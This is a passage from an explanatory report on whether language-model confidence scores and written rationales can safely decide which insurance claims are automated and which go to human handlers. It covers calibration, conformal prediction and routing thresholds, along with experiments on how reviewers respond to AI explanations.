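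*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the scores. In a wide group, the errors of overconfident and underconfident scores can cancel out. An insurer should therefore ask a vendor for the table used to calculate the ECE, along with the Brier score and AUROC.

### How well calibrated language models are

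Sánchez's test is the recent measurement closest to claims work. Each model answered the 41 questions three times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated on answers where it stated at least 90, with an average confidence of 94.5% and an accuracy of 94.8%. After Sánchez added irrelevant documents, its average confidence on those answers was 93.5% and its accuracy was 88.9%.

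The grading program probably made the models look more overconfident than they were, because it marked some right answers wrong when they used a different date format or abbreviation. Across the six models, 72% of the answers it marked wrong in the fuller folder had a stated confidence of at least 80. The share fell to about 50% under the provisional regrading, which is still high.

Other tasks give very different results. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predicted its chances of solving open mathematics problems. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models identified who wrote anonymous texts. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether models could tell generated faces from real ones.

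| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics problems | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| Identifying authors | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Identifying authors | Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| Identifying authors | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Detecting generated portraits | Llama 4 Maverick | 87.5% | 58.3% |

Confidence scores can be too low as well as too high. Claude models were underconfident on the authorship task, and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in under 0.5% of answers.

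Badly calibrated scores can still help with ranking. Khaitan and colleagues found an ECE of 0.51 but an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. An insurer could use scores like these to decide which claims a handler sees first, but not to estimate how many errors it would make by paying the highest-scoring claims automatically.

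ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was newer than several better-calibrated models. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, so an insurer that switches to a cheaper model may lose calibration as well as accuracy.

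### Recalibration on past claims

An insurer can correct miscalibrated scores without changing the model. In the invented table, it could show 0.90 instead of 0.95, 0.70 instead of 0.80 and 0.50 instead of 0.60. The ECE on those claims would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.142. For continuous scores, a common method is Platt scaling, which uses observed results to fit an S-shaped curve that converts the original scores into corrected ones. The insurer should fit the curve on one set of past claims and test it on another, since the curve is usually more accurate on the claims used to fit it.

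Recalibration changes the scores but keeps the claims in the same order, so it can't fix a score that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch compared several scores on the same model, which was right 81% of the time. For each score, they looked for a threshold above which at least 95% of answers were right, and measured how many answers scored above it. They then repeated the search on six sets of unfamiliar questions.

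| Source of the score | AUROC | ECE before recalibration | Share automated at 95% accuracy | Share automated on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained checker reading the model's internal state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Best trained checker reading only the text | 0.80 | 0.30 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Same model judging the answer in a second request | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
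| Model's own statement | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two scores with the lowest ECE were the least useful for automation. They stayed close to the overall accuracy, much like the system that shows 0.80 for every claim. Platt scaling cut the ECE of the best checker from 0.22 to 0.006. The tested model has only 2 billion parameters, and a stronger model might judge its own answers much better. Even so, an insurer should not choose a score by its ECE alone.

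### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past claims to determine which outcomes remain possible for a new one. Suppose an insurer has 199 past claims whose correct decisions are known and accepts an error rate of 10%. For each claim, the insurer calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct decision, so a high value means the model gave the correct decision a low probability. It sorts these values from low to high and takes the 180th, because (199 + 1) × 0.90 = 180. Say this value is 0.70.

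For a new claim, the insurer keeps every decision the model gives a probability of at least 0.30 (1 − 0.70). If the model gives "pay" 0.85 and "refuse" 0.15, only "pay" remains and the system can act on it. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, both decisions remain and the claim goes to a handler. The remaining decisions will include the right one for at least 90% of new claims on average, if the new claims come from the same population as the old ones. The method doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated.

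The 90% applies to all claims together, including those that go to a handler. If both decisions remain for 50 of 100 claims, those 50 can't count as errors, so all ten permitted errors could fall among the 50 automatic decisions, giving them an error rate of 20%.

Routing therefore needs a limit on errors among the claims that the system decides alone. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) sets such a limit for data fields that models extract from invoices and order forms. Its method uses held-out documents to find a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted fields within the limit, with a chosen level of certainty. The remaining fields go to a person.

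To be 95% sure that the error rate above a single threshold fixed in advance is below 5%, an insurer needs at least 59 checked claims above that threshold with no errors, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For an error rate below 1%, it needs at least 299. An insurer that tries many thresholds and keeps the best one needs more checked claims, because one of the thresholds may pass by luck.

### When a calibrated score stops working

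Recalibration and conformal prediction both assume that new claims resemble the old ones. After a flood, a home insurer may receive thousands of claims unlike those in its calibration set. In the table above, the best checker let through 62.1% of familiar questions but only 20.7% of unfamiliar ones, even with a newly chosen threshold. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that scores based on repeated answers had an ECE of 17.6%, and 30.5% on questions unlike those used in training. Extra training aimed at calibration lowered these figures to 9.7% and 18.2%, but a large gap remained.

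A change in the policy can cause the same problem even if the claims stay the same. Suppose the insurer removes the accident exception from clause 4.2. Paying for accidents during the waiting period was right in its past claims, so a model that keeps recommending payment will keep its high scores. The insurer has no claims under the new wording that could reveal the problem, so it has to test some before relying on the old threshold.

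Model updates also change calibration. In the portrait study, models tested in June 2026 were overconfident by up to 29 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was overconfident by 0.1 points. But that model was overconfident by almost 16 points on Sánchez's documents. An insurer therefore needs to measure calibration itself for each model version and type of claim.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed developers' reports on nine recent model families and found no calibration results in any of them. They also note that training a language model to be an assistant tends to harm its calibration, even when accuracy improves.

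Insurers can build an allowance for change into the threshold, but this may greatly reduce the share of claims they can handle automatically. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) calculates the share of transactions a fraud team could safely handle automatically, given the age of its checked cases. Assuming nothing had changed since the checks, the share was 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% on three datasets. With an allowance for change of 2.5% per period, it fell to 5.4%, 5.4% and 59.5%.

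Regular checks on automatic decisions keep the evidence up to date but reduce the work saved by automation. In the same study, people had to review 24% to 46% of transactions once these checks were included, compared with the 16% to 33% implied by the automation rates alone.

### Confidence in a step and confidence in the claim

A claims screen may show a score beside each fact or rule, such as 0.95 for "the injury was accidental". A high score for every step doesn't mean that all the steps are right. *InsClaimBench* has about 23 rule judgements per claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 95.48% of them. If errors occurred independently, the share of claims with every rule right would be

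0.9548²³ ≈ 0.35

The observed share was 36.90%. Part of the small difference arises because the number of rules per claim varies, from about 14 for critical illness to 28 for property. Repeating the calculation for each type of insurance gives 36%.

The close match might suggest that an insurer can simply multiply the scores, but the same calculation fails badly for other models:

| Model | Individual rules right | All rules right if errors were independent | All rules right, observed |
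|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.48% | 35% | 36.90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.58% | 28% | 31.96% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.85% | 14% | 26.43% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.48% | 13% | 15.03% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.31% | 7% | 14.68% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.13% | 4% | 26.51% |

Errors tend to cluster in one group of claims, which leaves more of the other claims free of errors. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, misjudged one property rule in 77% of property claims. Multiplying the scores assumes that errors are spread evenly, so it understates how many claims are entirely right.

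The product also doesn't measure the chance that the decision is right, because some rule errors don't affect the outcome. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the product is 35%, but 80% of its payment decisions are correct. Averaging the step scores would give about 95%, which is too high. An insurer that wants a score for the whole claim has to calibrate it on whole claims, with separate scores for the decision and the amount.

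### The routing formula

With a calibrated score for the whole claim, an insurer can work out when a review is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, L the cost of an error, c the cost of a review, and d the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch and correct. The expected costs are:

- automatic decision: pL
- decision after review: c + (1 − d)pL

The second line includes the errors that reviewers miss. The automatic decision is cheaper when pL < c + (1 − d)pL, which simplifies to

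p < c ÷ (dL)

If a review costs 20, an error costs 400 and reviewers catch every error (d = 1), the system should decide alone when the probability of error is below 20 ÷ 400 = 5%, which means a calibrated score above 0.95. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the limit rises to 20 ÷ (0.5 × 400) = 10%.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) treats routing as a similar trade-off between accepted errors, review costs and the losses that remain after imperfect review. It also limits the number of cases sent for review to what reviewers have time for. It forbids loosening the threshold after seeing the test results, because an insurer could otherwise adjust it until the system passed.

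The limit applies to each claim, not to the average of a group. Suppose 900 claims each have a 2% chance of error and another 100 each have a 20% chance. The average is 3.8%, below the 5% limit, but a handler should still review the 100. A vendor can therefore report that automatic decisions are 96% accurate even when some of those claims should have gone to a handler.

The size of the claim matters too. If an error on a house fire claim costs 80,000 and reviewers catch only half of errors, a review costing 20 is worthwhile whenever the probability of error exceeds 0.05%. No language model's score has been shown to be accurate for probabilities that low, so in practice a handler has to review such claims whatever the score.

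### When reviewers miss errors

Under this formula, worse review raises the limit and so appears to justify more automation. For a claim with an 8% chance of error, an automatic decision has an expected cost of 0.08 × 400 = 32. A review that catches half the errors has an expected cost of 36, made up of 20 for the review and 16 for the errors it misses, so automation looks better. But a review that caught every error would cost only 20, and the insurer could spend up to 12 more per claim on such reviews before they cost more than automation. The insurer should therefore find out why reviews miss so many errors before it removes the handler.

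Reviewers can also overturn recommendations that were right. If they do this to a share f of right recommendations, the review adds f(1 − p)L to the cost and the limit becomes

p < (c + fL) ÷ ((d + f)L)

With d = 0.5 and f = 0.02, the limit rises from 10% to about 13.5%. An insurer can estimate d and f by giving handlers sample claims with known answers, including some with wrong recommendations. Both values depend on how handlers respond to the scores and rationales, so a new display may change the right threshold.

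### Wrongful denials and overpayments

Using a single cost for all errors gives a wrongful denial the same weight as an overpayment. Suppose an average overpayment costs 400, but a wrongful denial costs 4,000 once the customer's unpaid bills, the complaint and any delayed treatment are included. If a review costs 20 and reviewers catch half the errors, the limit is 10% for recommendations to pay and 1% for recommendations to deny. d may also differ between the two, since a handler may find an overlooked exception harder to spot than an inflated invoice.

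L also has to include the customer's loss, even when it never appears in the insurer's accounts. An overpayment costs the insurer money, but a wrongful denial saves it money if the customer doesn't complain. If L includes only the insurer's losses, the formula could lead the insurer to automate the denials that harm customers most.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes routing with two thresholds. The system accepts cases with a probability above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. An insurer could apply this to a model's probability that a claim is payable, with a generous threshold for payment and a very strict one for refusal. The insurer could also omit the lower threshold, so that the system never refuses a claim by itself.

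### How much a threshold can automate

A strict threshold may leave little to automate if the model is weak. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) uses hospital records to illustrate the triage of requests for pre-authorisation. The model was right in only 35% of cases overall:

| Score threshold | Cases routed automatically | Accuracy among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86% |
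| 0.8 | 3% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rises steadily with the threshold, so the score works as a ranking. But a hospital or insurer that accepted an average error rate of 5% would still have to review at least 97% of the cases.

Letting a language model choose which cases to escalate is not a reliable substitute. In Sharma's fraud study, the agent could answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate". It never chose "escalate" in 60 borderline cases, and 21 of its verdicts were wrong. Sharma then tried a fixed rule that sent a case to a person if the agent disagreed with a fraud score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule caught two of the 21 errors and escalated no correct verdicts. Sharma designed it after seeing the same cases, so it may do worse on new ones.

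### Past decisions as the yardstick

All these calculations need a record of which decisions were right, and the easiest one to find is what the insurer's handlers decided. A score calibrated on that record predicts agreement with the handler, not correctness. If handlers routinely overlook the accident exception, a model trained on their decisions will refuse the same claims with high scores, and the calibration table will still show those scores as accurate.

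A model's rate of agreement with handlers can differ substantially from its accuracy. Suppose a model agrees with handlers on 95% of claims and the handlers are right on 95%. The model is right on every claim if all the disagreements fall on claims the handlers got wrong, but on only 90% if they all fall on claims the handlers got right. The insurer can't tell which case applies from the handlers' decisions alone, and a 10% error rate would exceed the 5% limit.

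Experts also disagree with each other. In *InsClaimBench*, the claims experts in each of two pairs agreed on about 91% of rule judgements. When two people disagree on a true-or-false question, one of them must be wrong, so the experts' average error rate was at least 4%, and higher if both got some questions wrong.

Appeals are a better check on some refusals, but not on overpayments. A more complete method is to have two experienced handlers decide a random sample of claims again from the file and the policy, without seeing the model's recommendation, its score or the original decision. A third handler can settle their disagreements. The sample should include automatic decisions with high scores, which no handler has seen.

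## How reviewers use explanations and scores

The routing formula depends on how many wrong recommendations reviewers catch, which depends partly on how they use the rationale and score. No published experiment appears to have measured this with claim handlers. The closest evidence comes from interviews at one insurer, two experiments with fraud analysts, and trials in medicine and other fields.

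### What claims staff have said

Benk, Weibel and Ferrario (2022), in *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations*, interviewed 14 employees of a Swiss insurer by video. Nine worked on models, mostly as data scientists. The other five (four case handlers and a case manager) used a system that classified claims, such as household or car damage, from the text they typed in. The researchers also watched these five use the system for about 20 minutes each.

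Four of the five thought the system looked for keywords, but it used machine learning to process the whole text. Some wrote to suit the system they imagined. One put the keyword first and the description after it, and another thought writing too much confused the system. Others gave as much detail as they could, to help the colleagues who would later manage the claim. Benk and colleagues warn that writing for the machine could lower the quality of the data the insurer later uses for training.

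The staff had no explanations in their daily work, so the researchers showed them pictures of two possible types. One highlights the influential words in the text, and the other describes a change that would have led to a different result. All five said they would welcome explanations, but some added that they would not have time to read them for every case. One was mostly curious, and another thought explanations would help new users. Highlighting might also strengthen the mistaken belief that the system matches keywords, so an explanation can be faithful and still mislead a handler about how the system works.

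Five people are enough to show that a habit exists, but not how common it is. Even if only 55% of the insurer's handlers wanted explanations, five picked at random would all say yes about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Approving of a picture in an interview is also very different from using a rationale to find a mistake. The most worrying comment may be one participant's remark that wrong outputs were no problem because the claim managers would correct them. That works only if the claim managers don't assume that the handler has already checked.

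Later evidence from claims staff concerns their attitudes to AI. In an analysis of Glassdoor employee reviews reported by Claims Journal (2026), 98% of adjusters' comments about AI were critical, compared with 53% across all jobs. One employee described spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI mistakes because supervisors did not verify anything. People choose whether to post such reviews, and many adjusters have reason to fear for their jobs, since adjuster job postings are down 55% from their post-pandemic peak. *The 4x Trust Effect of Human Oversight*, a survey of claims professionals by the vendor Wisedocs, found that the share with high trust in AI outputs rose from 2% to 22% when the question specified that experts validate them. Neither source measured whether people checking AI outputs catch errors.

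### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Like claim handlers, fraud analysts read a file, see a model's score and decide whether to let a payment through. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three professional analysts on real transactions from an online retailer, all with scores in the range where the model was unsure. The analysts worked first from the transaction data alone, then with the model's fraud score added, and finally with a feature attribution as well. The attribution listed the six largest contributions to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it, and came from SHAP or one of two similar methods, LIME and TreeInterpreter.

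In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under conditions closer to their normal work. They reduced the share of fraudulent transactions from half to the real rate of 15%. Analysts could escalate a transaction to a senior colleague as well as approve or decline it. The researchers also measured the share of possible revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions, because a missed fraud costs more than a blocked customer. They added two sham explanations, one with random features and one with irrelevant details such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

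| Information shown | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per decision | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds per decision | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 46 | 82% | 67 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 81% | 66 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 50 | 83% | 58 | 11.6% |
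| Data, score and random features | not tested | not tested | 83% | 56 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81% | 62 | 9.7% |

In the first study, analysts who saw a score worked faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, a drop that was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08). Adding explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy, but that gain was not statistically significant. In the second study, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding real explanations then slowed them down without improving their decisions, which were about as good with sham explanations.

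Accuracy is a poor measure in the second study. With fraud at 15%, approving every transaction would have been right about 85% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. The revenue figures are more useful, and they show no significant differences.

Amarasinghe and colleagues added 600 seconds for each escalation, so the average times partly reflect how often analysts escalated. Analysts escalated 5.9% of transactions when they had only the data and 2.2% when they also had the score. Those escalations add about 35 and 13 seconds to the averages, so fewer escalations account for roughly 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. With SHAP, by contrast, about 10 of the 16 extra seconds came from analysts working more slowly.

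The analysts' own ratings would have led to a different conclusion. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with the real explanations. They also rated the quality of information much lower in the sham explanations, but did not escalate more transactions or make better decisions as a result. An insurer would therefore learn little about its handlers' decisions by asking whether they liked the rationales.

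Neither study can rule out a moderate effect. Each used three people, who saw the information in the same order, so practice may explain some of the differences. In the second study, each version included only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% with SHAP. That difference could be due to chance, but a real drop of that size would matter to a fraud team. In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations helped them decide where to look. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and a screen that showed the relevant data first so that they did not have to scan the whole transaction.

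### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

The explanations in the fraud studies were lists of features, but many claim handlers now read prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Martens and colleagues found in 2025 that general users preferred a written story to raw SHAP output in 93% of cases. The stories also improved users' understanding of the model but did not change how often users agreed with it.

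Trust, agreement and correct decisions are separate outcomes, and an explanation can change one without the others. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people planning nurses' shifts. Participants looked more at the explanation area when explanations were shown, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the AI's advice. But they did not accept more of the advice or feel more confident in their decisions.

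Several recent trials compared a recommendation alone with the same kind of recommendation plus written reasons:

- Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people online to predict whether students would pass a class or adults earned above a certain income. GPT-4o supplied the predictions and three styles of explanation, from neutral to extremely persuasive.
- Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 medical students choose medicines for 15 patients. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time.
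- Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied 228 evaluators who screened 48 entries to an innovation competition.
- Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with advice from GPT-4.
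- A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared lay people with primary care physicians on skin diagnosis. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports its main figures.

| Trial | Confidence | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marusich and colleagues | No clear change in how well it matched accuracy | Higher with neutral explanations | No significant change |
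| Khanna and colleagues | Up 4.6 points even when the model was wrong | Higher, especially when the model was wrong | Up 6.3 points when the model was right, down 4.9 when it was wrong |
| Lane and colleagues | Not reported | Higher | No improvement |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasons | Not reported | About the same when the model was wrong | Up 7.2 points |
| DHInsights, lay people | Often higher, whether or not the model was right | Higher | Larger gain when the model was right, larger loss when it was wrong |
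| DHInsights, physicians | Better matched to accuracy | More resistant than lay people | No significant change |

Explanations most often increase agreement but leave accuracy about the same. Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They found that people followed wrong predictions more often when given an explanation, and that this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. The most persuasive style of explanation gained no extra agreement and slowed people down. The slowdown was probably larger than measured, because the researchers started the clock only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen.

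In the medical student trial, explanations did help on average. Out of 1,000 decisions, the model would be right on about 734 and wrong on 266, so the change in correct decisions would be

(734 × 0.063) − (266 × 0.049) ≈ 46 − 13 = 33

Whether an insurer would want that trade depends on which decisions change. Suppose the 46 were avoided overpayments of 400 each and the 13 were wrongful denials costing 4,000 each, as in the earlier routing example. The explanations would then save 18,400 and cost 52,000.

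Lane and colleagues found that evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations. The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejecting an entry, so the result bears directly on claim denials. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the research, which found that written reasons led evaluators to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. Evaluators who received reasons were less likely to overrule a wrong recommendation. The panel's view is itself a judgement, and nobody yet knows whether the rejected entries would have succeeded. Still, a rationale for refusing a claim has a similar advantage over one for paying it, because a single valid-looking ground is enough to justify refusal.

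The radiology trial is the best evidence for explanations, but part of its result comes from a difference in the accuracy of the advice. The model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format, radiologists with step-by-step reasons scored 94% and those with only the diagnosis scored about 90%, which was not a significant difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasons. Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses in both groups, so the reasons did not seem to make errors more persuasive.

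Expertise seems to protect people from wrong advice, but not reliably. In the skin trial, a wrong recommendation reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6% without an explanation and by 21.1% with one. Physicians were harder to mislead. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* states that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but their 25.8% improvement was not significantly different from the 17.7% improvement with an explanation. Among the medical students, those who knew more and were suitably unsure of themselves lost the most from explanations of wrong advice (12.4 points), while weak but confident students gained the most overall. An insurer therefore can't assume that wrong advice won't mislead its most careful handlers.

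Some trials may overstate how often people follow wrong advice, because participants have little at stake. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), people judging whether online reviews were fake discounted wrong advice more often when they had more money to lose, whether or not they saw an explanation. Handlers are accountable for their decisions, which may make them more careful than paid volunteers. They also work through long queues under time pressure, which few trials reproduce.

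### What a confidence score adds

Even a well-calibrated confidence score helps only if reviewers respond to it sensibly. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, in which adding information about the model's uncertainty to its prediction improved decisions.

In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence*, participants were more confident in their decisions when the system displayed high certainty, and the displayed certainty affected their confidence more than whether the advice was right. The differences were small, at most about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But they mean that a score that overstates how likely the system is to be right can also make the person who is supposed to catch the error overconfident.

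A score can also make a persuasive rationale more harmful. Khanna and colleagues gave some students a single recommendation and others the top two options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the model was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. The researchers suggest that the probabilities made students unsure and the explanation then persuaded them to choose the wrong option. The study was testing a suggestion from earlier research, including work by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, that showing uncertainty would protect against overreliance.

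In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, the quality of the explanation mattered more than confidence, which did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. An insurer that relies on scores to make handlers cautious should therefore test the score and the rationale together, since it can't predict their joint effect from separate tests.

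### Persuasion or cheaper checking

Researchers disagree about how explanations affect overreliance. Some argue that a fluent reason makes a recommendation look more reliable than it is, so people accept more wrong outputs. Bansal and colleagues reported this pattern in 2021, and Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when it explains its answers. Khanna and colleagues offer a reason for this. People who are guessing tend to hesitate, so a good explanation from a person is often a sign of knowledge, whereas a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers.

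In the other account, people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes how Vasconcelos and colleagues used this idea to reinterpret the earlier failures. In some experiments, the task was so easy that people could do it as quickly as they could read the explanation. In others, the explanation was as hard to follow as the task itself. The explanation saved no checking effort in either case, so there was no reason for it to reduce overreliance.

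The two accounts fit into one rule. Let q be the handler's own estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, V the time the handler thinks is worth spending to catch one error, and t the time a check takes. The handler checks when

q × V > t

Suppose a handler would spend up to 60 minutes to catch an error and thinks 5% of recommendations are wrong. A check is then worth up to 3 minutes. If finding the clause and the medical record takes 8 minutes, the handler accepts the recommendation without checking it. A rationale with links that cut the time to 2 minutes makes the check worthwhile. But if the same rationale is so convincing that the handler puts the chance of error at 2%, a check is worth only 1.2 minutes, and the handler skips it despite the links.

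Most of the results fit this rule. In the student and income tasks, no document contained the answer, so an explanation could persuade people but not help them check it. The same is largely true of judging whether an innovation is promising. The fraud analysts still had to look through the transaction, and the list of features gave them more to read. Lay people could not verify claims about a skin lesion, while physicians could compare the explanation with their own judgement. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

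This interpretation was formed after the results were known, and most of these trials did not vary how much effort checking took. There is also evidence that providing sources does not always prevent people from relying on wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gave 46 physicians a model's answers to questions about skin conditions, with up to five source passages for each, without telling them that some answers and citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led to false reliance, even though they had the passages to read.

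Whether a written reason helps a claim handler find errors probably varies within a single file. In the earlier claim about blindness, a link to the policy's definition would cut the handler's check to a few seconds. There is no such check for whether physiotherapy was "reasonable and necessary", so a written reason is more likely to persuade the handler than to help them find an error.

### What a useful rationale contains

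If cheap checking is what makes a rationale useful, its contents should follow from what the handler has to check. Suppose that in the medical claim, the hospital's triage note records that the customer felt dizzy before falling. An illness might then have caused the injury. A rationale for paying the claim could have four parts:

| Part | Example | Support from experiments on reviewers |
|---|---|---|
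| Decisive clause and evidence, with links to the page | Clause 4.2 lifts the waiting period for accidents. Page 3 of the hospital record describes an accidental injury. | Some. *AI, Take the Wheel* found better switching when explanations cited specific evidence, but outside insurance. |
| Strongest contrary fact | The triage note on page 1 records dizziness before the fall. | No direct test. Results on listing alternatives are discouraging. |
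| What is missing | The file has no test results that explain the dizziness. | No direct test. |
| What would change the decision | If an illness caused the fall and the policy does not treat that as an accident, the waiting period applies and nothing is payable. | No test of its effect on correct decisions. |

The links should lead to the exact passage. A reference to "the policy" saves the handler no time, and a link to a clause that does not support the decision can do harm because it looks like evidence.

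The contrary fact raises the handler's estimate of the chance of error, which the rest of the rationale tends to lower. It also shows where an error would be, which a score of 0.80 can't do. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues as evidence that explanations help more when they show where and why the AI might fail.

How the rationale presents the other side matters, though. In one version of the radiology trial, the model listed its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each. When both the top diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with 31% when they saw a wrong diagnosis with no explanation. The comparison is rough because the groups saw different sets of wrong answers. But a list of options with reasons may look thorough without giving the reader anything to check. One fact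 with a page number is more promising, although someone would still need to test it on claim handlers.

The last two parts are based on reasoning about claims work. A refusal may be wrong because a document is missing, and nothing prompts a handler who reads only the file to ask for it. The condition that would change the decision tells the handler which fact to check with an extra phone call. Both parts also add reading time, and the Swiss claims staff already doubted that they could read an explanation for every case. An insurer could show the decisive clause and the contrary fact first and leave the rest one click away.

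Rationales should be plainly worded. Marusich and colleagues found no benefit from persuasive language, and MIT IMES reports that lay people in the skin trial found vague or generic explanations more convincing. An insurer should therefore be suspicious of a rationale that handlers like but can't trace to a page.

### Asking for the handler's view first

An insurer could also hide the recommendation until the handler has recorded a view. The handler could then compare the two, and would be less likely to read the file only for facts that agree with the model. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the skin trial's findings point towards this design, but this is a suggestion, not a result.

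In the medical student trial, forming a view before seeing the advice was not enough to stop explanations of wrong advice from making students less accurate. Every student first assigned probabilities to the five medicines, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without this step.

Forming a view before seeing the model's recommendation may help more when the handler is confident in that view. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence before seeing the model's answer. Those with the lowest confidence adopted the model's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest. This was an exploratory analysis, and people were probably more confident on the puzzles they found easy. The result still suggests that a hurried guess beforehand would do little to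 stop a handler from simply adopting the recommendation.

The clearest benefit of recording a handler's initial view is that it helps the insurer identify why the handler approved a wrong denial. Without that record, the insurer normally can't tell whether the handler missed the exception or noticed it but deferred to the model. A handler who missed it may need training on the policy, while one who deferred may need a better rationale or more authority to disagree.

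If handlers assessed every claim in full before seeing the recommendation, most of the time the model saves would be lost. It would be quicker to have them answer one narrow question first. For example, before a recommendation to refuse appears, the handler could answer whether any exception restores cover. The insurer could also require a full assessment before the recommendation appears for a random sample of claims, and for those where an error would cost the customer most.

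### Planting known errors

An insurer can plant errors to measure how many its own handlers catch with its own screen, which none of these trials can show. It takes closed claims whose correct decisions experts have confirmed, attaches a wrong recommendation with a rationale and score to each, and places them in the normal queue. It then counts how many the handlers correct or escalate. Closed claims are the safest choice because no customer is waiting for the result, but the software must still block any payment or letter.

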